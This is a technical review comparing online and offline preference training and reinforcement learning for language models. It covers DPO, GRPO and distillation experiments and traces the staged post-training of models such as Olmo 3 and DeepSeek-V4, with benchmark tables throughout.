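Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how often a model needs fresh answers to train on. They used one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to generate answers while another trained. They updated the generating copy after every change to the trained copy's weights in online training, after every 5, 10 or 100 changes in "semi-online" training, and never in offline training. Even the offline pairs were therefore the model's own answers, written before training began.

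They trained separate models for mathematics and for chat. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and DPO learned from pairs of one right and one wrong answer. For chat, the prompts came from real ChatGPT conversations. A reward model scored the answers, and DPO learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as the judge, and the score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge.

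| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9 | | |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, the online and semi-online results were too close to rank, and offline DPO scored 3.5 to 5 points lower. In chat, offline DPO gained less than half as much as online DPO on AlpacaEval. GRPO did worse than online DPO on AlpacaEval but better on Arena-Hard. The timing of sampling therefore mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO.

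The case for semi-online training is weaker in chat than in mathematics. Updating the copy of the model that generates answers every ten steps gave an Arena-Hard score closer to offline DPO's than to online DPO's, and training was unstable when the copy was updated every 100 steps. Where it works, semi-online training is attractive because the GPUs that generate answers can work through many batches without waiting for new weights.

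Changes to the loss made little difference in mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no substantial effect from pairing every right answer with every wrong one, or from adding GRPO's loss to DPO's. Adding an SFT term didn't help either, although Pang and colleagues had found it essential on GSM8K. This is probably because the chosen answers lost little probability in these runs, so the term had nothing to correct.

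Sampling may not account for the whole gap, because in some runs the reference model was updated along with the generating copy, which lets the policy drift further from its starting point. Without these updates, online DPO's mathematical answers could become very short and its reward could fall.

### Training on mathematics and chat together

Lanchantin and colleagues also used online DPO to combine the two kinds of task. GPT-4o judged both chat benchmarks here, so the AlpacaEval figures differ from those above.

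| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training only on chat lowered the mathematics score by more than 12 points, and training on chat after mathematics erased the earlier gain in mathematics. Mixing both tasks in each batch kept almost all of that gain and gave slightly better chat results than training on chat alone.

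Some of the extra improvement in chat may come from more data. The chat-only model trained on 1,000 prompts, while the mixed run had 50,000 chat prompts and the run that ended with chat had 100,000. The difference in chat prompts can't explain why mathematics training raised the chat-only model's AlpacaEval score from 62.8 to 71.9. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the chat benchmarks contain mathematics and programming questions, on which a reward model alone is a poor guide.

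The chat scores don't measure general ability. The mixed model beat the untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama on AlpacaEval, 65.6 to 43.5, but scored ten points lower on MATH-500.

### Why fresh answers help

When a program checks the answers, online training has an advantage because each new answer gets a new, usually correct label. With human preferences, however, the reward model in RLHF may have been trained on the same pairs that DPO would use. If so, its scores for new answers can't contain more information about people's preferences than those pairs do.

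Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove this formally in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Online and offline methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum. They then tested the prediction by training Pythia models to write summaries. For the online version, they fitted a reward model to the preference pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Offline DPO had the same starting model, human data, loss and number of updates. Online training still had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap was about the same when they used only a fraction of the data.

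Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) had already tested some simple explanations for the gap in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained small models with IPO and compared online and offline policies at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. Online training generally did better, and its best result was higher on all four datasets.

One possible explanation was that online training covers a wider range of answers. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run and trained a new model on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. In random order, the same pairs were little better than the ordinary offline data on three of the four datasets, though a small amount of shuffling did no harm. An answer therefore seems most useful when the policy is currently likely to write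 something similar. This may be because the model learns little from a pair once it has stopped making the mistake in the rejected answer, and old pairs don't include its newer mistakes.

Better answers didn't close the gap either. Tang and colleagues generated pairs of answers with a finished online policy, which was much stronger than the model being trained, but offline training on these pairs barely improved on SFT. Both answers in a pair were probably good, so the lack of contrast between them may have contributed to the weak result.

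In the same study, offline policies ranked 60–70% of the dataset's answer pairs correctly and online policies less than half, yet the online policies wrote better answers. A lower DPO or IPO loss on a fixed dataset is therefore weak evidence of a better model.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes the gap to poor regularisation, because offline methods have only fixed data and don't properly restrain the policy on answers outside it. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but their online and offline runs used the same form of regularisation, and in earlier work an explicit KL penalty didn't completely close the gap.

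Their own explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model has to learn what makes a summary good, while a policy has to learn which token to choose at each step. With limited data, training can find a fairly accurate reward model more easily than a good policy. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among the policies that are best for such a simple reward. Two results support this explanation. Their reward models predicted unseen preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, and much smaller reward models were almost as good as larger ones at picking the best summary from a set.

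If this is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks:

- **Two-word summaries.** Online training improved the win rate by only about one point. This has another possible explanation, because there are far fewer two-word summaries and a fixed dataset can cover more of them.
- **Summaries scored by ROUGE-L.** This measure counts how many words of a human-written summary appear in the model's version in the same order. A judge would need to know the human summary, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the model had not reached its limit.

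Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, separate the reward model's contribution from that of new answers. They fit a reward model to DPO's own preference pairs, then use its predictions to soften the labels. Ordinary DPO treats the chosen answer as certain to be preferred. Their method replaces that certainty with

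$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{p}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the reward model's probability that a person would prefer the chosen answer, and $\alpha$ sets how much the original label counts. If $\hat{p}$ is 0.7 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, for example, the target is 0.76.

Offline DPO on Pythia 2.8B had an average win rate of 63.3%, as judged by a larger reward model instead of humans. Using softer labels from a reward model raised this to 68.0% without any new answers. That was half the gain from three rounds of DPO on newly sampled answers, which reached 72.7%. Training took 0.92 hours for offline DPO, 1.55 hours with softer labels and 2.67 hours for the three rounds.

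Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy and a reward model on randomly flipped labels. The policy could memorise the labels, while the reward model's accuracy stayed at chance. This suggests that a separate reward model helps partly because it is less able to fit noise. But this difference can't explain the gap that Lanchantin and colleagues found in mathematics, where the same checker labelled the online and offline answers. Online answers and the reward model both seem to matter, and how much each matters seems to depend on where the labels come from.

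### When online training has no advantage

An inaccurate reward model can also make the policy worse. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the preference labels, three rounds of DPO still had a higher win rate than offline DPO (54.4% compared with 49.1%). When they flipped 45%, the win rate fell to 11.3% for three rounds of DPO, compared with 37.6% for offline DPO. Labels that noisy are close to random, and each new round trained the policy further on the reward model's mistakes.

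*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that online training did better for models with 8 and 70 billion weights when both approaches used the same judge. It adds that the advantage may disappear when a developer has only human-labelled pairs, because online training then depends on a newly trained reward model.

The starting model also matters. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct gained most from its own answers, reaching 44.5% on AlpacaEval after two rounds, but weaker models did better with public answers at first. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) cautions more generally that online preference training can choose only among answers the model produces. If good answers are very rare, sampling more often doesn't solve the problem.

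### Eight algorithms at four sizes

Most of these experiments used one or two model sizes. Li compared eight algorithms on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, all trained on GSM8K's arithmetic word problems. This comparison took about 55 of the study's roughly 240 training runs. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly in the required format. SGRPO is a version of GRPO, and the table omits two other versions, which did much worse.

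| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO (online) | 32.5 | 58.0 | | |

SimPO was the worst of these methods at the three smaller sizes but the best at 7B. SFT fell from the best offline method at 1.5B to the worst at 7B. Li concludes that rankings reverse with scale and that developers should test methods at the size they plan to release.

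The 3B column shows why this conclusion needs care. The untrained 3B model scored lower than the 0.5B model, but mainly because of its formatting. With flexible scoring, which also accepts correct numbers in other formats, it scored 62.9%. Flexible scoring changes the results at 7B too:

| Training | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | |
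| SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

(The 3B scores for SFT and DPO come from earlier runs, so they differ slightly from those in the previous table.)

With flexible scoring, SimPO falls from first to fourth of the five methods at 7B, behind DPO, IPO and KTO. SFT is still last, so part of the reversal remains. At 3B, all three methods appear to lower accuracy by around 20 points, whereas strict scoring shows gains for SFT and DPO. However, flexible scoring isn't a perfect measure of arithmetic. SimPO's 7B score was lower with it than with strict scoring, perhaps because the program picked up a number after the answer. Much of the difference between methods probably lies in how the models present their answers.

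The effect of size is also hard to isolate. Li trained all the weights of the smaller models but trained the 7B model with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights. As a check, Li ran LoRA at 3B and got scores similar to those from full training. But those scores mostly reflect formatting, so they are weak evidence of how LoRA affects mathematical ability at 7B.

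Li didn't run online reinforcement learning at 3B or 7B because each run needed two GPUs, so the evidence that it beats the other methods comes only from the 1.5B model. There, it scored 8.9 points higher than offline DPO but used 2.8 GPU-hours, compared with 0.33. At 0.5B, it used far more compute than DPO and did slightly worse. Li's main comparison left out online DPO, so it's unclear how much of the 8.9-point gain came from fresh answers and how much from GRPO's loss. Results from Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that fresh answers probably contributed more.

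The comparison between SFT and DPO has a similar problem, because the training data differed as well as the method. SFT used the dataset's reference solutions, while the preference methods used pairs of the model's own answers.

On other tests, the differences between methods almost disappeared. Five of the 1.5B models differed by 19.3 points from best to worst on GSM8K, but by only 0.54 points on MATH, which has harder competition problems. With 5,000 questions and scores near 27%, each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the differences are too small to rank the methods. On three tests of science questions and common sense, the trained models were within 0.3 points of the original model on average.

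Li takes this as evidence that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. But none of these models trained on competition problems, so the result shows only that practice on easy problems didn't transfer. The methods might still differ in how well they teach hard problems. The result also doesn't rule out harm from narrow training. Chat training sharply lowered mathematics scores in experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, though they used a different model, different data and a reward model.

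### The test of DPO variants

Li also trained the 1.5B model with 20 preference losses, including standard DPO, and ran each one five times. Standard DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K. Testing 19 alternatives makes it likely that one will look better by luck, so Li required a p-value below 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. By this standard, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

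This supports using standard DPO as a default, but it doesn't show that the variants are equivalent. ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO (p = 0.013) and DPOP averaged 3.9 points more (p = 0.019), but five runs were too few to confirm gains that large under such a strict threshold. ORPO's lead may be real, because it includes an SFT term and SFT itself did better than DPO at this size.

Li used each variant's published default settings, and some might have done better with tuning. The repeated runs may also be less independent than they seem. A software fault had kept the order of the training data the same across supposedly different runs. Li fixed it and repeated the main comparison at 1.5B, but 12 of the 20 variants had identical final losses in all five of their runs.

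Li estimates that the choice of loss function changes GSM8K scores by about one point, compared with about nine for online rather than offline training and about 50 for model size. This order is plausible and agrees with Lambert's view that the choice of variant matters far less than the starting model and the data. The sizes of the effects are less reliable. For instance, DPO's score rose by about 68 points between the 3B and 7B models with strict scoring, but by about 42 with flexible scoring.

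### Reinforcement learning against imitating correct answers

If a program can check answers, a developer can avoid reinforcement learning by using rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which means sampling many answers, keeping the correct ones and using them for SFT. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared this method with GRPO on Qwen3 4B Base, using puzzles that apply several operations to a range of whole numbers, such as finding the median of the squares of all the multiples of three in the range.

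Fine-tuning and GRPO used the same prompts and checker. On the easy and mixed sets of 100 prompts, each method also had 19,200 sampled answers. Chaudhry tried nine settings for each fine-tuning set-up and only one for GRPO, so poor tuning of the simpler method is unlikely to explain the results.

| Training | Easy prompts | Mixed prompts | Selected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on correct answers | 65.9 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
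| GRPO | 74.3 | 78.8 | 77.8 |

The untrained model scored 67.3%, so fine-tuning on correct answers hardly helped, while GRPO gained 7 to 11.5 points. Most of GRPO's improvement came on hard puzzles. The fine-tuning data contained few of these because the model rarely solved them. In the mixed set, only 595 of 7,961 correct answers were to hard puzzles.

Chaudhry had expected the choice of prompts to explain most of GRPO's lead. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when the model's answers to it are all right or all wrong, so it automatically concentrates on prompts of intermediate difficulty. But giving the fine-tuning method a selected set, containing only prompts that the untrained model got right some of the time, didn't help.

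Fresh answers explained part of GRPO's lead. With three rounds of sampling and fine-tuning, accuracy on the selected prompts rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap to GRPO. This gain is uncertain because repeating the evaluation on another machine could change a score by up to 2.3 points.

Chaudhry cites two earlier studies in which similar methods came close to GRPO. Both sampled new answers throughout training, and one used about 860,000 problems. Lanchantin and colleagues found that semi-online DPO did as well as GRPO in mathematics when they refreshed the answers every 100 updates. Chaudhry's repeated fine-tuning refreshed them only about every 650, so more frequent sampling might have closed more of the gap.

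DPO and GRPO also learn from wrong answers, which fine-tuning on correct answers discards. Chaudhry cites work in which training only by penalising wrong answers often matched GRPO. Wang and colleagues found that this penalty could eventually push the model towards its final answers in DPO, but in PPO and GRPO it mostly worked against the reinforcement of good answers. This opposition may stop the model from settling too early on one approach. Chaudhry's experiment doesn't separate this effect from those of GRPO's larger updates or more frequent sampling.

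Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce the largest gains. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested whether models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights would rely on a supplied passage when answering a question. GRPO helped only a little, SFT on examples of conflicting information helped moderately, and DPO helped most, with nearly perfect results on questions like those in its training data. The GRPO runs didn't use rewards designed specifically for this behaviour, which may be why they lagged. GRPO has an advantage on arithmetic puzzles because checking the final number tests almost everything the developer wants. For using a source faithfully, a preference pair may describe the desired behaviour better than a simple reward does.

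## How one base model becomes several different models

Developers of released models usually combine several methods and choose different data for each product. Olmo 3 is unusually useful for studying the results because the Allen Institute for AI published the checkpoint from every stage.

The family's three lines, Think, Instruct and RL-Zero, differ in their starting points and data.

| Line | Starting point | SFT examples | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning prompts |
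|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (32B) | Base model | 2.25 million | 200,000 | 104,869 |
| Instruct | Think's SFT checkpoint | 2.15 million | 259,922 | 171,950 |
| RL-Zero (mathematics) | Base model | None | None | About 13,300 |

Think and Instruct use similar numbers of SFT examples, but only the Think examples contain long reasoning. At seven billion parameters, SFT used 45.4 billion tokens for Think and 3.4 billion for Instruct.

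### The Think line, stage by stage

The table shows how the 32-billion-weight Think model's scores changed. The last two columns come from a single reinforcement learning run. The developers released the model as Olmo 3 after 750 steps and as Olmo 3.1 after 2,300, so the two versions differ only in how long this stage lasted. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise, unusual instructions, and PopQA tests recall of often obscure facts.

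| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | Final 3.0 | Final 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety tests | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

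No training stage improved every score. DPO raised the AlpacaEval chat score by 9.5 points but lowered both instruction-following scores. Reinforcement learning then nearly doubled the IFBench score but returned the AlpacaEval score to exactly its value after SFT. Repeated AlpacaEval runs of the same model have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the 9.5-point fall.

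Whether DPO or reinforcement learning improved mathematics more depends on how long the reinforcement learning ran. DPO added 4.5 points on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning had added 1.8 points after the 750 steps used for the first release, and a total of 7.4 points after 2,300 steps.

The rise on IFBench is fairly easy to explain, because the model had practised something very similar. About 30,000 of the reinforcement learning prompts required it to meet up to five checkable constraints, which came from IFEval and from a training set made to accompany IFBench. *Olmo 3* still treats IFBench itself as an unseen test. The improvement on safety tests is harder to explain. It came almost entirely during the extended run, although none of the reinforcement learning datasets was specifically about safety.

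The fall in the AlpacaEval score is also puzzling. When the developers trained a seven-billion-weight model only on IFEval-style prompts, its IFEval score rose and its AlpacaEval score fell. Adding other kinds of prompt, including chat prompts scored by an AI judge, prevented this trade-off. The 32-billion-weight model was trained on a similar mixture, but its AlpacaEval score still fell.

### Whether reinforcement learning makes DPO unnecessary

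Reinforcement learning comes last, so it might make up for a missing DPO stage. The developers tested this on the seven-billion-weight Think model by running 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from each of two checkpoints, SFT and DPO. The average covers ten benchmarks.

| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 45.8 | 77.9 |
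| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 48.6 | 75.9 |
| SFT, reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 50.2 | 82.3 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points to the average and reinforcement learning alone added 1.8. Together they added 4.0, close to the sum, which suggests they mostly improved different things. The evidence is modest because each score comes from one run and some of these benchmarks are noisy.

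The value of DPO also varied by task. On OMEGA, a set of mathematics problems that the reinforcement learning data covered directly, models reached about the same score after reinforcement learning with or without DPO first. On AlpacaEval, reinforcement learning improved scores little, and the DPO model kept its lead. The DPO checkpoint also solved more AIME problems at least once in up to 32 attempts, which would give reinforcement learning more successes to build on.

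### The Instruct line

The table follows the 32-billion-weight version of Instruct, the short-answer model, and repeats the final Think scores for comparison.

| Benchmark | Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO | Final Instruct 3.1 | Final Think 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 83.3 |
| IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 68.1 |
| MMLU | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 86.4 |
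| AlpacaEval | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 69.1 |
| Safety tests | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 83.6 |

Instruct starts from Think's SFT checkpoint, which scored 66.2% on AIME 2025. Another round of SFT, on answers without reasoning traces, cut this to 8.2%, while the MMLU score fell by only about six points. The model may not have forgotten its mathematics, since it had also learned to leave out the long working that competition problems need.

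DPO and reinforcement learning then raised the AIME score to 57.9%. Some of this recovery may come from longer answers. The developers allowed up to about 16,000 tokens per answer during reinforcement learning and note that AIME scores rise with length.

Training on long reasoning still helped the short-answer model. In a test with seven-billion-weight models, an intermediate Instruct model that had first gone through Think's SFT averaged 47.8 over ten benchmarks, compared with 44.5 for one that had not. It scored 5.6 points higher on MATH and 0.1 higher on AlpacaEval, and its answers were hardly any longer. A model that shows no long reasoning may therefore owe part of its score to training on it.

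Instruct's SFT data also included about 228,000 examples of calling tools such as web search. On a sample of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the seven-billion-weight model answered 3.3% correctly from memory and 79.2% with search tools. On LitQA2, which asks about scientific papers, access to a paper database raised Olmo's score from 24.4% to 38.2% but lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's from 36.0% to 29.8%.

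### The RL-Zero line

RL-Zero is trained without example answers to imitate, so it shows most clearly what reinforcement learning does to a base model. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the mathematics version improved rapidly for the first couple of hundred steps and slowly after that.

An updated version, Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero, levelled off at a higher score of around 50%. Its developers attribute most of the improvement to raising the maximum answer length from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens and no longer excluding over-length answers from training. So two models with the same base and training method can differ noticeably because of details that a summary of the method would leave out.

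*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* tested RL-Zero models on GSM8K's easier arithmetic problems, including versions trained for code and instruction following.

| Model (7B) | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 56% | 94–97% |
| RL-Zero versions | 49–61% | 94–97% |
| Think | 93% | 94–97% |

All of these models could solve almost every problem, but Think was far more reliable. Surprisingly, RL-Zero did no better than the base model on single attempts. The prompt's wording may be partly responsible, since Olmo's developers found that RL-Zero training worked much better with plain prompts than with the special formatting that other post-trained models use.

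RL-Zero also improved little at tasks its rewards didn't cover. An AI judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with over 97% for Think and Instruct.

### Two other pairs of models with a shared base

Two organisations trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models for similar purposes. Meta made its Llama 3.1 Instruct models through several rounds of SFT and DPO, with preferences from human annotators. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) started from the same base models and used SFT, DPO and RLVR.

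The eight-billion-weight version of Tülu 3 averaged 64.8 on its developers' benchmarks, and Meta's model of the same size averaged 62.2. The gaps on some individual benchmarks were larger. Tülu 3 led by 34.5 to 24.2 on AlpacaEval and 85.5 to 75.2 on safety, while Meta's model led by 71.2 to 68.2 on MMLU. The Tülu team chose the benchmarks and used many of them to guide its work, which probably helped its model's scores.

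DPO produced most of the improvement after SFT in Tülu 3, raising the average score from 60.4 to 64.4. RLVR added 0.4 points, far less than reinforcement learning later added to Olmo 3.1 Think on mathematics and instruction following.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 also share a base, but DeepSeek trained them for different purposes. R1 scored about twice as high as V3 on AIME 2024, and 65.9% to V3's 36.2% on LiveCodeBench. V3 was slightly better at recalling facts in Chinese and at following instructions, where it scored 86.1% on IFEval to R1's 83.3%. The comparison probably understates the effect of reasoning training, because V3's SFT data already included material from an earlier model in the R1 series.

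### One set of weights with several modes

Developers don't always need a separate model for each kind of answer. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B can answer with or without a reasoning section, and Olmo's developers tested it both ways.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 32B, thinking | Qwen3 32B, not thinking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 70.9 | 21.3 |
| ZebraLogic | 88.3 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 90.2 | 57.5 |
| MMLU | 88.8 | 85.8 |
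| IFEval | 86.5 | 87.5 |

The two columns look like two different models. The gap between them on AIME is more than twice the 20-point gap between Olmo's final Think and Instruct models, which do have different weights.

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains how Qwen3 models switch reasoning on and off. Alibaba fine-tuned the largest models on a mixture of answers with and without reasoning. To turn reasoning off, the software puts an empty reasoning section at the start of the reply, and the model has learned to answer directly after it. The smaller Qwen3 models learned both modes from the larger ones. A later version, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, has no switch, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

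An empty reasoning section also works on models that never trained with one, but it lowers their accuracy. When researchers tried it on Olmo 3 Think, accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on geometry problems.

Newer models offer different levels of reasoning effort. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three modes: Non-think, High and Max. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train specialist models for each mode, with different length penalties and output limits, and then combined them. Max mode also adds an instruction to the prompt telling the model to be as thorough as possible.

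The table compares the lowest and highest settings for two model sizes, Flash (284 billion weights) and Pro (1.6 trillion). HMMT is a mathematics competition, SWE Verified tests the ability to fix real software faults, and SimpleQA Verified tests factual recall.

| Benchmark | Flash, Non-think | Flash, Max | Pro, Non-think | Pro, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2026 | 40.8 | 94.8 | 31.7 | 95.2 |
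| LiveCodeBench | 55.2 | 91.6 | 56.8 | 93.5 |
| SWE Verified | 73.7 | 79.0 | 73.6 | 80.6 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 23.1 | 34.1 | 45.0 | 57.9 |

For competition mathematics, the mode matters much more than the size of the model. Size matters more for factual recall, where Pro without reasoning beats Flash at full effort. The mode makes less difference to software repair, perhaps because even in Non-think mode the model works through many steps and gets the result of each one.

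DeepSeek's standard prompt for mathematics includes an instruction to reason step by step. The Non-think scores on HMMT therefore reflect ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, and the extra 50 to 60 points come from much longer reasoning that the model learned in training. The token limit, about 8,000 in Non-think mode compared with 384,000 in Max, may also explain part of the gap.

A line in the system prompt sets Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) to one of four levels of reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the developers split the sampled answers to each prompt into groups, each with a length penalty for one level. Training on all levels together did no harm at the higher levels and helped keep their reasoning from growing too long. But it left fewer answers at those levels in each training step, and these answers drove most of the new capability. The developers therefore reserved some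 prompts for the higher levels.

### Combining several models into one

DeepSeek-V4's training reverses the Olmo process. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, programming and instruction following, using SFT and then GRPO. It then used on-policy distillation to train a single model to imitate more than ten of them.

In on-policy distillation, unlike the ordinary kind, the student writes the answer and the teacher gives its own probabilities for each next token along the way. DeepSeek minimises

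$$\sum_{i} w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. This is the same divergence as the penalty in RLHF, but a specialist takes the reference model's place, and the pull towards it is the whole objective.

A version that needs less computation uses only the token the student wrote. The advantage is the teacher's log-probability for that token minus the student's. If the student gave the token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the advantage is log 2, or about 0.69, so training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is about −1.39. DeepSeek found this version noisy and often unstable, so it instead compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary.

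*GLM-5* (2026) describes a different use for the technique. The Chinese company Z.ai trained the model in successive reinforcement learning stages and found that later stages could damage skills from earlier ones. It therefore ended training with on-policy distillation, using the model's own earlier checkpoints as teachers. The teacher provides a signal for each token, so the method needs only one answer per prompt rather than a group.

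### What current developers disclose

The table below summarises the post-training that developers of open-weight models have described, mostly in reports from 2026. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) covers the two models in the last row and notes that their public reports are less detailed.

| Model | Post-training described |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | SFT on other models' reasoning, DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkers and an AI judge |
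| Qwen3 | SFT on long reasoning, reinforcement learning for reasoning, merging of modes, general reinforcement learning; distillation for smaller models |
| GLM-5 | SFT, reinforcement learning for reasoning and general tasks, distillation from earlier checkpoints |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Specialists trained by SFT and GRPO, then distillation into one model |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | SFT, on-policy distillation from a larger model, then reinforcement learning with checkers and RLHF |
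| Nemotron-Cascade 2, KAT-Coder-V2 | Distillation across several domains or from specialists |

Only Olmo 3's entry includes DPO, although Apertus 1.5 also had a DPO stage. Reinforcement learning and distillation are now much more common in these descriptions.

DeepSeek has also changed how it does RLHF for tasks that a program can't check. The model being trained now judges answers, using rubrics and written reasoning, in place of a separate reward model that gives a single score. Reinforcement learning improves the model's judging along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this needs few human annotations and gives robust scores. However, language models tend to prefer their own answers, so a model that judges itself could miss its own errors.

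Closed laboratories disclose much less. In their system cards, they usually name broad techniques, such as RLHF or reinforcement learning for reasoning, but not the order of the stages, the amount of data or the scores after each stage. Outsiders can compare the finished products but can't tell which stage caused the differences.

### How much post-training explains

If two released models differ in both base and post-training, their scores don't reveal how much each contributed. Suppose two companies each have a base model and a post-training recipe, and someone could test all four combinations:

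| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | 50 | 60 |
| Base B | 55 | 85 |

The first company releases base A with recipe 1 and scores 50. The second releases base B with recipe 2 and scores 85. Switching from recipe 1 to recipe 2 accounts for 10 points of the 35-point gap if measured on base A, but 30 if measured on base B. Because the recipe's effect depends on the base, there is no single correct share. Outsiders usually see only the scores of 50 and 85.

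Real models can fill in parts of such a table. Olmo's Think and Instruct models share a base but had different post-training recipes, and they differ by 20 points on AIME 2025 but by fewer than six on MMLU. DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro have different bases and broadly the same recipe. Pro's base scored 25 points higher than Flash's on SimpleQA Verified. After post-training, Pro still led by 24 points at maximum effort, although the test conditions were not identical. The finished models were almost level in competition mathematics, partly because both were close to a perfect score. Post-training therefore seems to explain much of the variation in mathematics and style between current models, but much less in factual knowledge.

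Even this depends on comparing the right modes. With reasoning on, Olmo 3.1 Think beats Qwen3 32B by seven points on AIME 2025. Without a separate reasoning section, Olmo 3.1 Instruct beats the same Qwen model by almost 37 points. The larger gap reflects how each developer handles short answers more than it reflects the underlying models.

Training on tasks that resemble a benchmark can also distort comparisons. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) found that newer base models did better than older ones on MMLU and GSM8K, even with equal pretraining compute. Most of this advantage disappeared after they fine-tuned all the models on the same task data, apparently because the newer models had already been trained on more material like the tests. A post-training method can look better for the same reason, as with Olmo 3.1's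 training on IFBench-style instructions. A fair test of two methods would first train both models on the same task data.

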